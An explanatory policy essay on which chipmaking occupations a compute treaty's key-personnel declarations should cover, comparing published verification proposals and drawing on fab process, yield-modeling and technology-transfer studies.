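# Which semiconductor roles a compute treaty's key-personnel declarations should cover

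## What a chip personnel declaration would be for

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits or monitors the chips and computing power used for advanced AI. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts rely on the fact that training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. A state that joined would report its chips to a verifier, the international body or rival state that checks compliance. In a personnel declaration, the state would also report who holds certain chipmaking jobs, or how many people do, giving the verifier a better chance of noticing a chip factory that the state had not reported.

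No published proposal appears to list the semiconductor roles that a personnel declaration should cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Only two include any monitoring of where researchers work, and neither divides chipmaking into occupations. Drafters would have to work out a declaration's scope from the general logic of verification and from how factories make chips.

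### Why counting chips is not enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and continue until they were installed in a declared facility.

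The verifier takes the opening stock of chips, adds what the declared fabs produce, subtracts what operators destroy, and compares the total with what inspectors find. A hidden fab defeats this method because its chips are never counted. Inspectors could visit every declared data center, match every serial number and find nothing wrong. A hidden fab is also worse than a hidden stockpile, since it keeps producing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips come under control, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If a hidden fab were operating, the verifier would have to keep searching.

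*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that declarations are correct from checking that they are complete. A state that means to cheat will do it wherever the checks are weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it there. The older nuclear safeguards agreements, for example, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards.

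A hidden chip fab is unlikely at present. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the necessary plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judge a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build, and think that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to expose one. The risk grows as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, because a smaller and cruder fab would then be enough. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to become hard to detect before hidden fabs do. A personnel declaration therefore guards against a risk that is small now but could grow, which limits how much intrusion a state could reasonably accept from it today.

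### Why a hidden fab needs people as well as machines

Most ideas for finding an undeclared fab concern buildings and purchases. Baker suggests using satellites and other intelligence tools to spot construction, monitoring what fab suppliers sell, and conducting challenge inspections, which are visits to a specific suspect site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds controls on critical machines and on materials such as silicon wafers. Each method has gaps. A new building can pass for a legacy fab, which uses older processes to make chips for products such as cars and appliances. A state whose own companies make chipmaking tools doesn't need to buy them abroad. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets member states trade equipment for making advanced non-AI chips.

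Experienced people are harder to do without. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a state would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without them. This is a judgment in a short catalog entry, not the result of a study, so it does little to show which experts matter.

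A recent case from China gives it some support, though it concerns a chipmaking machine and not a fab. In December 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Daily Sabah (2025), that former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML sells them. The company says it has never sold one to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. So the ban kept the finished machine out of China, but the project went ahead using what its engineers already knew.

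They relied on more than knowledge. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) mentions parts from older ASML machines, and Asia Times (2025) describes a network of companies and state institutes, coordinated by Huawei, with thousands of engineers. At the time of the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

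The engineers worked under false names inside the compound, so a verifier would have learned nothing from a list of its staff. A record of who had left ASML and where each of them went next would have been harder to falsify, but the states and companies that lost the engineers would have had to provide it.

### What the verifier would gain

A declaration would mainly give the verifier a baseline. Suppose a state declares 300 senior lithography engineers in the first year. In the next year's update, 270 are still with the same employer, 20 have new employers, 6 have retired, and 4 are missing from the record. The verifier asks about the 4. Most will have ordinary explanations, such as an illness, a family move, or a new career. But if all 4 left the same team in the same month, or if several of the 20 joined a company with no visible product, the verifier has a reason to look further and some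 idea of where. This evidence would help the verifier decide where to point satellites and whether to ask for a challenge inspection, though it would not prove that a secret fab exists.

A declaration would also give inspectors a list of people to interview. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher and Thiergart include employee interviews among their measures for inspecting fabs. The host state has a large say in whom inspectors meet unless they have a list, which lets them draw names at random or ask for the former colleagues of somebody who has disappeared.

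Such interviews can work even when people lie, since a group may struggle to keep its story consistent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that a violator can confine the secret to a few well-vetted people and watch them closely. That is harder in a fab, which needs many specialists at once. Still, a specialist's former colleagues may know only that the person left.

The obligation to declare has two further uses. If an intelligence agency finds a working specialist whom the state never reported, the omission is itself a breach, even if no one has yet found where the specialist works. Inspectors could also compare a fab's staff with its production, much as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that they compare its declared capacity with its real capacity. A fab with twice the process engineers it needs might be training a second crew.

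The main weakness is that declarations would miss anyone who was never in the baseline, such as a graduate trained in secret or a recruit from a state outside the treaty. Automation could make this worse. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If AI also took over much of the analysis in a fab, a state would need fewer experienced people, so fewer people on the list would go missing.

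### The steps of chipmaking and the people at each

A fab builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Machines first deposit a thin film across the wafer, then coat the film with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto this layer, and lithography engineers keep the pattern sharp and aligned with the layers beneath. Etching machines then remove the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Deposition and etch engineers set the gases, temperatures and timings for their steps.

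The cycle repeats, with cleaning, heating and polishing in between, until the wafer has gone through hundreds of steps. Process-integration engineers make those steps work together, since a change that improves one step can ruin a much later one. Yield and defect analysts use measurements from wafer inspections during the process to find out why chips fail and to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Test engineers check the finished chips electrically. Packaging engineers, often at a different site, connect the chips to external circuitry and, for AI chips, to stacks of fast memory.

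Two roles are involved in every step of the sequence. Field-service engineers work for the equipment makers and install, maintain and repair the tools in customers' fabs. Fab managers decide on staff, schedules and purchases for the entire line.

Scher and colleagues define chipmaking equipment with a similar list: lithography, deposition, etch, metrology (measurement), test and advanced packaging. A personnel list that only paired each tool with the people who run it would leave out process integration, yield analysis and management, which belong to no single tool.

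### Who counts as declarable

Naming an occupation does not yet say which people a state must report. A treaty could draw the line in four ways.

| Basis | Example of a declarable person | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Site or employer | Any engineer on the payroll of a declared fab | Someone who moved to an unlisted company before the first report |
| Job title | Anyone with the title "lithography engineer" | Someone whose employer changes the title |
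| Task performed | Anyone who adjusts exposure settings on production wafers | Someone who did this until last year |
| Past experience | Anyone with two years of process integration at a leading-edge fab in the past decade | Someone who learned the work elsewhere |

The employer test is the easiest to check because inspectors can use payrolls and badge records. The title test is nearly as easy, though companies use titles differently. The task test comes closest to matching what a hidden fab needs, but to check it, inspectors would have to understand the work and watch it being done. Only the test of leading-edge experience, meaning experience with the newest processes used for AI chips, still covers people who have retired or left the industry.

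For AI researchers, Scher and colleagues combine two of these by proposing to track the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on neighboring ones. For chipmaking, they suggest that monitoring companies might cost less than monitoring individuals, because a small rogue group would struggle to build its own fab. That argument is sound for rogue groups but much weaker for a government, which can move people from a monitored company to an unmonitored one. A workable rule might list people by employer at first, then use their experience to decide who stays on the list.

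The state could report names or only numbers. A count by category ("Site A: 120 lithography engineers, 45 field-service engineers") reveals nobody's identity, and inspectors can check it against a payroll. But a count doesn't capture experience, so a state could send 30 veterans to a hidden fab, replace them with 30 beginners and report the same total. A list of names would reveal the swap, and the verifier needs one to choose interviewees. It would also intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong and give rival states a recruiting list.

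Coded entries could be a compromise. The state would keep the names, give the verifier a number and a work history for each person, and name the people in a random sample on request. Baker describes a similar routine for chips, in which inspectors choose serial numbers and the operator has to produce the matching hardware.

The hardest choice is how many people to declare, whichever form the declaration takes. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 staff at ten large hardware companies, then suggest that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. The larger figure is a rough guide to fab skills, because Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, account for more than half of it. A verifier could follow a few thousand people individually, but a list that short would omit deputies, recent retirees and capable engineers in older fabs. A state planning a hidden fab would recruit from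 these groups because nobody was watching them. A list of several hundred thousand would include most of these people, but ordinary turnover would produce far more departures each year than a verifier could investigate.

A state has to fill every essential role to run a secret fab, since even a fab with lithography engineers cannot run if nobody can repair its tools. The verifier only needs to notice people leaving one of those roles. A declaration could therefore leave out most occupations, as long as it covered nearly everyone in the ones it included and the state could not quickly train or import substitutes. Covering half of the people in every role would be worse, because the state could staff its fab from the other half. Whether any chipmaking role meets both conditions depends on how long the work takes to learn and how many people outside the leading-edge fabs can already do it.

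## What AI treaty proposals say about monitoring people

Under a treaty, inspectors can ask people what they have seen, or the verifier can keep track of where they work. A personnel declaration would mostly help track where people work, but the published proposals contain far more about getting information from them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protection, four include interviews or human intelligence (information from people with inside knowledge), and three include inspections of chip fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for example, includes whistleblower protection and fab inspections but no interviews. Only the catalog by Scher and Thiergart combines fab inspections with some monitoring of researchers' jobs.

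The proposals also differ in whom they would question or track. The table compares five of them and shows how close each comes to covering the people who make chips. The most skeptical of the five is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

| Proposal | People it would question or track | Nearest it comes to a chipmaking role |
|---|---|---|
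| Scher and Thiergart | People working on AI development | Fab employees, whom inspectors would interview |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | "The most relevant employees" of AI developers and their suppliers | Staff of companies that supply AI chips |
| Harack and colleagues | "Anyone in a designated group" | Chip companies such as Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC |
| Scher and colleagues | Researchers with a past in restricted topics or a job in "adjacent areas" | "Researchers and engineers involved in semiconductor design and manufacture" |
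| Scher | "High-risk" organizations and researchers | Fab companies such as TSMC and China's SMIC |

### Staff as witnesses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, describes six layers of checks, each meant to verify compliance even if the others fail. Three use devices built into AI chips or attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. A state could begin interviews long before anyone had designed and tested new monitoring hardware. Intelligence work may succeed even if the suspected state refuses to cooperate. According to Baker's earlier study of nuclear verification, nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations through intelligence.

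All three layers depend on a violation needing many people. Large AI projects do involve many people. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. For chipmaking, the paper's evidence is a single interview. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told the researchers that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. Several layers of staff must approve the change, software enforces those approvals, and physical tests check for anomalies.

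The paper uses this to argue that a state could not easily slip a sabotaged design into production at an ordinary fab. The evidence is weaker for a hidden fab, where everyone who signs off would already be in on the secret. It does suggest that chipmaking spreads knowledge across many employees, though the interviewee did not say which ones.

To let a verifier hear from staff, the paper proposes that the state regularly send employees to an office the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower. Each employee could check the parts of the state's declaration that concerned their work. With a personnel declaration, the verifier could also show engineers the list for their team and ask whether anyone was missing.

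Sending everyone would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so the paper proposes sending mainly the most relevant ones. But a state could lie about who is relevant. A footnote lists three possible checks: looking for public traces such as publications and social media, testing whether people know what their role requires, and comparing the number of people declared with the usual number for the role. People in the group might also reveal that the state had left others out or sent impostors.

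That footnote is the closest any of the five proposals comes to a method for checking a personnel declaration. Its checks would work unevenly in a fab. Publication records may not help with a technician who repairs etching machines, who may never have published anything. Questions about the work would expose someone falsely declared as a lithography engineer but would not reveal a real one whom the state had left out. Comparing headcounts could reveal omissions, but only if the verifier knew how many people a fab of that size normally has in each role, and the paper doesn't give those figures.

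The paper does give estimates for one hardware specialty, the security researchers who study how to attack and protect chips. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices would probably need such researchers. One academic put their number at 100 to 200 in the United States, including graduate students, and another put it at 200 or more in Europe. The first added that only a handful of American groups do very good work on attacks, and that they know each other. The paper concludes that a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report violations.

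The numbers are rough, but the reasoning would suit a chipmaking declaration. The method is to start with a task the violator cannot avoid, then work out who can do it and whether they are few enough to monitor. None of the five proposals applies this method to lithography, process integration or tool repair. The paper's list of people who might know about hidden computing power includes construction crews, maintenance staff, security guards, and finance and legal staff. Chipmakers appear only as suppliers because the violation the paper considers is a hidden data center.

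Automation would leave fewer witnesses, but according to the paper, some people would probably remain even if AI took over the engineering, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. A fab might also need people to install and repair its machines long after AI had taken over the analysis. The paper suggests that states could require automated engineers to report violations, but a violator could disable the reporting.

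### Restrictions on chip research

Scher and colleagues go further toward tracking people. Article VIII of their draft treaty restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Two of the five restricted categories are "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of better AI chips. According to the notes, monitoring is feasible largely because advanced chipmaking is so complex and concentrated. A new way to make AI chips outside that system could produce chips the verifier can't monitor. States would allow some of the restricted research under monitoring and ban the rest. They could not fund, host, teach or otherwise help anyone do banned research.

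Article IX of the draft provides for tracking the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighboring areas. The United States and China could also interview these people, with their home state present to prevent misconduct, and could place auditors inside selected organizations. Each state would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields.

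Together, the two articles already cover some semiconductor engineers. An engineer who helped develop a leading-edge process before the treaty has worked on a restricted topic, so Article IX would allow the verifier to track that person. An engineer who keeps an existing process running has not advanced the technology and is covered only if the verifier treats the work as a neighboring area. Field-service engineers' work is even further from what the draft calls research.

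A hidden fab could copy a known process, so it might need engineers who can run a process more than engineers who can develop one. The draft covers the developers better. Its notes describe monitoring semiconductor engineers as an optional extension that states could add if they accepted the extra cost. That cost would be considerable, because chip companies employ far more people than the roughly 5,000 researchers the draft counts at the top AI companies.

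Scher returned to the subject in 2026 with a catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Scher expects a treaty to require high-risk organizations and individuals to declare themselves to the verifier. A person counts as high-risk if their lawful work resembles restricted research or if they have the expertise and resources to do restricted research. The catalog gives the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic as examples and names no fab occupation.

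For chips, Scher would have fab companies help the verifier check that new products had not improved in forbidden ways. This check could expose banned research behind a chip from a declared fab, but a hidden fab would never submit its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers a later stage, the export of finished chips.

### Monitoring companies in place of individuals

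The draft's cheaper alternative, monitoring chip companies instead of individual engineers, would give the verifier less to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most of these chips. The companies already keep payrolls and entry records, so they could report staff numbers at little cost.

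A government, unlike a small rogue group, could get around this monitoring by moving people. For example, it could send 200 experienced people to work at a hidden fab while keeping them on a declared company's payroll. Company monitoring has a fair chance of catching this, because the 200 would stop entering their usual building. Scher notes that companies already use entry logs and network activity to catch employees who secretly hold a second job. A company under the government's control could forge the logs, but an inspector who visited the declared fab might still notice that people were missing.

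The government could also have the 200 resign. The company would report the departures correctly but would not know where the people went. Or the government could call on people who retired or changed careers before the treaty began, who would not appear in any company's current records. A treaty that monitored only fab companies would also miss field-service engineers, who are on the equipment makers' payrolls.

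Company monitoring works best while people are still employees, and a state can get around it by having them leave. A treaty could cover that gap without following everyone if companies reported their staff in the declarable roles and the state had to account for anyone who left one. If 1,000 people held those roles and 80 left in a year, the verifier would have 80 people to ask about. At that rate, there could be 400 after five years, so the treaty would need a rule for when to stop asking. People who retired before reporting began would need a separate declaration based on their past experience.

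Trade secrets are another obstacle. Harack and colleagues list as an open research question whether companies such as Nvidia and TSMC could prove that they follow agreed rules without giving away secrets. Even a table of staff numbers could help a competitor, since a sudden rise in process-integration engineers might show that a company was having trouble with a new process. Monitoring companies would probably cost less than monitoring individuals, but nobody has yet worked out a way to do it that the companies could accept.

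### When the state chooses who knows

Several earlier papers, including *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, present whistleblower programs as a way for a state to make its claims believable. Harack and colleagues doubt that this works when the stakes are high. An interview helps only if the person knows something and is willing to say it, and a state can interfere with both by keeping knowledgeable people away from inspectors, giving secret work to loyal staff, and threatening the families of anyone who might talk. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblower programs can help in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

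The report also calls tracking people likely infeasible. Even if an AI system watched every listed specialist all day, the state would still have to show that nobody else could do the forbidden work. The system's records would also be valuable to foreign spies, since where key people live and work can be sensitive. The report favors monitoring hardware because it considers a full count of advanced AI chips much easier than a full count of the people who could know a particular fact.

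The papers that disagree have some authors in common. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, is one of the Oxford report's 27 authors. So is Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Oxford report states that its authors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

The other proposals offer partial replies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that careful vetting might work, but argues that hiding something often requires help from outsiders. A state that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and that company's staff could reveal the project. A hidden fab would run the same risk if it needed outside engineers to install its machines.

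Other measures would make it safer or more profitable to report violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty. Scher's catalog cites an American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The catalog also includes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who accepts. These measures would make it riskier to assemble a secret team, but nobody knows how often they would work on people a state had carefully vetted.

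A personnel declaration is less exposed to this objection because it does not depend on the specialist talking. Even a loyal engineer's absence from a declared fab can be noticed. Requiring loyalty also leaves the government fewer people to choose from. If 150 people in a country can do a job and the government trusts a third of them with the secret, it can choose from only 50. Taking 30 of them would remove a fifth of the country's specialists from their normal jobs. Taking 30 people from a role with 10,000 qualified people might go unnoticed.

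Completeness is a bigger problem for declarations. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can easily show inspectors what a known team is doing, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Their report offers one partial remedy in a footnote about secret chip production. The more skilled people a country uses in its known fabs, the fewer it has left for hidden ones, so a verifier may be able to estimate roughly how much secret production is possible.

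For a single role, the verifier can estimate how many people are available to work in a hidden fab by subtracting the number doing the work in declared fabs from the number in the country who can do it. If 1,000 people are qualified and 900 work in declared fabs, at most 100 are available. But if the true total could be as high as 1,200, as many as 300 could be available, which might be enough to staff the role several times over. The method is therefore useful only for roles in which the verifier knows the total fairly well and the state cannot quickly train more people.

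### What the proposals leave undefined

A verifier would also need to know what to do when someone is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for clarification first, then investigating the organization or employees more closely. The strongest response in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a challenge inspection. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year and open the site within 24 hours.

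Those rules assume that the verifier has a site in mind, but an engineer's absence does not identify a site to inspect. The draft's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must also approve each inspection by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Neither proposal indicates how many missing specialists would justify an investigation, or whether four missing lithography engineers should worry the verifier more than forty missing test engineers.

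The draft also sets no time limit on tracking people who once worked on restricted topics. For AI researchers, that may just be cautious. But someone who left a chip fab 15 years ago may know only processes that AI chips no longer use. Those skills would matter again if older processes became good enough to make chips for dangerous AI.

The largest gap in the proposals is the vagueness of the words that decide who is covered: "relevant", "adjacent", "high-risk" and "designated". Even with a complete staff list from TSMC, an inspector could not use these words to decide whether a personnel declaration should include a yield analyst but not a test engineer. To choose between the two roles, drafters would have to know what each can provide that a chipmaker could not get from their colleagues, their software or the equipment makers' manuals.

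## Engineering evidence on what each fab role knows

A fab's written process recipe sets the gas flows, temperatures and times for every step. Studies of real fabs suggest that the recipe leaves out some of what a chipmaker needs to know, and that a state would do badly if it staffed a hidden fab with bright beginners and a copied recipe. The most detailed studies date from the 1990s and early 2000s and follow companies more than individual jobs, so they are better evidence of which knowledge is hard to transfer than of who has it.

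The five roles most likely to appear on a list involve quite different work:

| Role | Typical work in a week | Part of the process the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography engineer | Checks line widths and alignment, adjusts focus and exposure, approves new masks | One type of step, repeated for every patterned layer |
| Process-integration engineer | Compares electrical results between batches, runs experiments, agrees changes with each team | The whole sequence |
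| Yield or defect analyst | Sorts defect images, compares them with machine alarms and wafer histories, proposes a cause | The whole sequence, through measurements |
| Field-service engineer | Replaces worn parts, recalibrates machines, installs upgrades | One family of machines, often in several companies' fabs |
| Fab manager | Sets priorities for staff, wafers and purchases, settles disputes | The whole fab, in summary |

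### What the recipe leaves out

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, study the gap between how a process should run on paper and how it runs in a factory. Their model follows a factory's knowledge of its process over time:

knowledge = starting knowledge + a × learning effort so far − b × recipe changes so far

Here a is how quickly engineers learn, and b is how much each change disrupts what they have learned. Yield rises with knowledge, but each extra unit of knowledge raises it less. A better recipe may cut costs in the long run, but it makes some of the engineers' experience out of date. Terwiesch and Xu show that freezing the recipe at first may be best for a company that understands the process poorly, when learning is difficult, demand is growing fast and the product will not sell for long.

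Intel has followed such a policy, which it calls Copy Exactly, since about 1991. It equips a new fab with the same machines as the development fab, even when newer models are on sale, and its engineers copy details as small as the number of bends in a pipe. Terwiesch and Xu report that production yields fell behind those of the development fab when Intel transferred its 1.0-micron process without this policy, but kept pace when it copied its 0.5-micron process exactly. Other improvements at Intel between the two generations may explain part of the difference.

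A state with a declared leading-edge fab could use the same method to build a hidden one. It would need fewer people who can invent a process but would still need people who know the original well enough to notice when the copy behaves differently.

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes such a group at a chipmaker given the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics. Multiplex develops each process in one fab and then moves it to a larger one. Six to eight months before the process is certified, the company sets up a transfer team of 20 to 30 people. Five subteams, each with at least one process engineer and one equipment engineer, handle lithography, implantation (firing charged atoms into the silicon), thin films, etching and metal wiring. The team also includes a test engineer and one or two people who plan operator training.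 Both fabs partly process more than 200 test wafers so that engineers can compare the results, and the larger fab's yield has to come within 1 percent of the first fab's.

At Multiplex, staff from the receiving fab spend six months to a year at the development site, and the integration engineers go first. The company compiles a large binder of specifications, including a section on failure patterns. But documents often cover one step at a time and omit failed experiments. According to Appleyard and colleagues, the details of those experiments may exist only in an engineer's lab book or memory, so the engineer has to be present during the transfer.

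A cheating state might need a similar team of 20 to 30 people. That is few enough to hide among ordinary departures, although they would come from several particular roles, probably in the same fab and at about the same time. Honest chipmakers also send engineers away for months, so a verifier would have to know about planned transfers to recognize an unexplained one.

### Lithography and process integration

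A hidden fab would need lithography engineers, because every patterned layer goes through their machines. A state without EUV machines would need these engineers even more, because older machines can make the finest patterns only by splitting each one across several exposures, which engineers have to align with one another. An engineer can learn from manuals how to operate a lithography machine, but not how a particular machine drifts between services or how the light-sensitive coating behaves on a film that another team recently changed.

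Lithography engineers mostly see their own part of the process. If their pattern is perfect but a much later heating step makes the transistors leak, they may have no way to find the cause. Integration engineers have to trace such faults to the step responsible.

The other company that Appleyard and colleagues studied, which they call Supreme Technologies, had great trouble with this. Supreme was developing a process for a new memory chip. The process had more than 100 steps, and about 90 percent of them were new, compared with a typical 50 to 55 percent. The engineers met every morning to report what they had found the day before and what had gone wrong. Once a week, the managers responsible for each part of the process answered technical questions from senior management. The company planned to have a basic version running within two years. After 18 months it rebuilt the core team, keeping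 only one original member, and the new team took another 18 months to get the process working.

So a company with experienced staff and its own records needed about three years. The case does not show how much of the delay came from a shortage of integration skill, since Supreme's managers blamed an overambitious plan. A hidden fab that copied a working process would avoid much of this trouble, but it would still need some integration engineers because two fabs are never quite the same. Even Multiplex had to allow for differences in altitude and temperature between its sites.

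Appleyard and colleagues do not say how long it takes to train a beginner in either role. The six to twelve months at Multiplex were for people who already worked in a fab and only had to learn a new process. A beginner would presumably need considerably longer, and longer still in integration, because that job requires some understanding of every other team's work.

### Why yield limits a hidden fab's output

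*Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), course notes from Berkeley, distinguishes line yield from die yield. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive the process. Wafers are lost when somebody mishandles them, skips a step or runs the wrong recipe. Die yield is the share of chips that work on the surviving wafers, and it is the harder problem for large AI chips.

The simplest model of die yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If there are D defects per square centimeter on average, a chip with an area of A square centimeters has an average of A × D defects. The chance that it has none is:

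Y = exp(−A × D)

Nvidia's H100 is about 8.14 square centimeters. The table compares it with a 1-square-centimeter chip, which is closer in size to many phone and laptop processors.

| Defects per cm² | Working chips, 1 cm² | Working chips, 8.14 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.03% |

At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, a fab could sell small chips at a profit but would have to throw away nearly all large ones. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100. About 27 of them work at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, but only about one works at 0.5. A hidden fab processing 1,000 wafers a month would need less than two weeks to make 10,000 working AI chips at the lower defect density and almost ten months at the higher one.

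Published yields can therefore mislead anyone who does not know the size of the chip. *KeyBanc's TSMC/Intel/Samsung yield benchmark (1/13/2026)* (Chen, 2026) quotes analysts who put the yield of Intel's 18A process at more than 60 percent and that of TSMC's 2-nanometer process at 70 to 80 percent at launch. If the 60 percent figure were for a 1-square-centimeter chip, the same defect density would give a yield of less than 2 percent for a chip the size of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* similarly warns that Intel may have made its wafers more consistent without reaching its target for defect density.

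The simple formula exaggerates the difference because real defects tend to cluster. Several may land on one chip and none on its neighbors. A common formula that allows for clustering is Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c), where a smaller c means more clustering. With c = 2, an H100-sized chip has a yield of 51 percent at 0.1 defects and 11 percent at 0.5. The ratio between the two yields is about 5, compared with 26 under the simple formula. Chipmakers can also switch off a faulty section of a large chip and use the rest.

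A state could also avoid large chips. If it divided the same circuitry among four chips of about 2 square centimeters each, the simple formula would give each chip a 36 percent chance of working at 0.5 defects per square centimeter. Engineers could test the chips and join only the good ones. But then the state would need designers who could divide the circuit and packaging engineers who could connect the chips well enough for them to work as one.

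The central problem for a fab that makes large chips is reducing defect density (D). A test engineer can show that 59 of the 60 chips on a wafer have failed. Yield and defect analysts then have to trace the failures to one or more of several hundred steps. Some failures are caused by stray particles, and others by a step that has drifted outside its limits. According to Appleyard and colleagues, such drift is a more serious problem in new processes than in mature ones.

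In *SemiFA*, Kaushik (2026) describes this work from seven years' experience in chip manufacturing. When inspection machines find too many defects, an engineer compares images of the wafer with a reference image, then checks the machines' alarm logs and the wafers' history. A complete analysis takes days to weeks, of which reviewing the images and writing the report can take several hours. Junior engineers may miss a subtle connection between a defect and the state of a machine, and much of what senior engineers know is unwritten. Kaushik does not say how long training takes, but the account suggests that analysts learn largely by working through many cases.

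A commercial fab could hardly survive without these people. Appleyard and colleagues estimated the cost of bad yields for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips, assuming that each wafer cost $1,000. A chip cost about $15 before yield losses. One company that entered the market early with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yields, and in an extreme case the extra cost was $1,465. A government might be willing to pay that much extra for AI chips. The delay would be harder to accept, since a longer campaign needs more silicon and chemicals and gives the verifier more chances to notice.

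Yield analysts are nevertheless hard to monitor. Much of their work is with data, so an analyst at a declared fab could study measurements from a hidden one without being absent from work, whereas someone who repairs an etching machine has to be at the machine. The state would have to trust the analyst and protect the connection, but the personnel record would show nothing unusual.

### How quickly a fab can learn

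The best-known evidence on learning in fabs comes from the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing project at the University of California, Berkeley, which collected data from fabs around the world. Nile Hatch and David Mowery used the project's records to track the defect density of new processes quarter by quarter. Appleyard and colleagues summarize an early version of this analysis, which Hatch and Mowery published in 1998 as *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

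Fabs learned from experiments and problem-solving as well as from production volume, and they improved faster when managers assigned more engineers to that work. Fabs that started with many defects had difficulty catching up, especially with the finest processes of the time. New processes did better when the company had a dedicated development fab, located it near the production fab and used identical equipment in both. Even so, some of what engineers learned during development applied only where they had learned it, and the company lost this knowledge when it moved the process.

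These results suggest that experienced engineers are especially important to a hidden fab, since engineers at a small plant can learn without making millions of chips. But the plant cannot be too small. Supreme's development fab had at most one each of several critical machines, so engineers had to wait for their experiments.

Terwiesch and Xu cite a model in which each halving of waste takes about the same effort. If that were true of defect density, halving it from 0.5 defects per square centimeter would raise the yield of an H100-sized chip from roughly 2 to 13 percent. A second halving would raise it to 36 percent and a third to 60 percent. If each halving took six months, the fab would need about 14 months to reach 0.1. A team without experienced analysts might take twice as long or never reach that level.

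Hatch and Mowery also found that introducing a new process slowed improvement in a fab's older processes, because engineers left their usual work to fix the new one. Similarly, if a state moved 15 of a declared fab's best engineers to a hidden site, the fab's defect density might stop falling. Inspectors who compared staffing with production might notice, although yields also stall for many innocent reasons.

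Some of the evidence counts against a list of individual experts. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, found that semiconductor manufacturers learned faster when they screened and trained their own staff. Manufacturers with high turnover did worse than their rivals, but hiring people with earlier experience in the industry significantly reduced learning. If veterans carried the essential knowledge with them, hiring them would more likely have increased it. Appleyard and colleagues similarly write that hiring a rival's best process engineers "may be necessary, but it is not sufficient" to reproduce a process.

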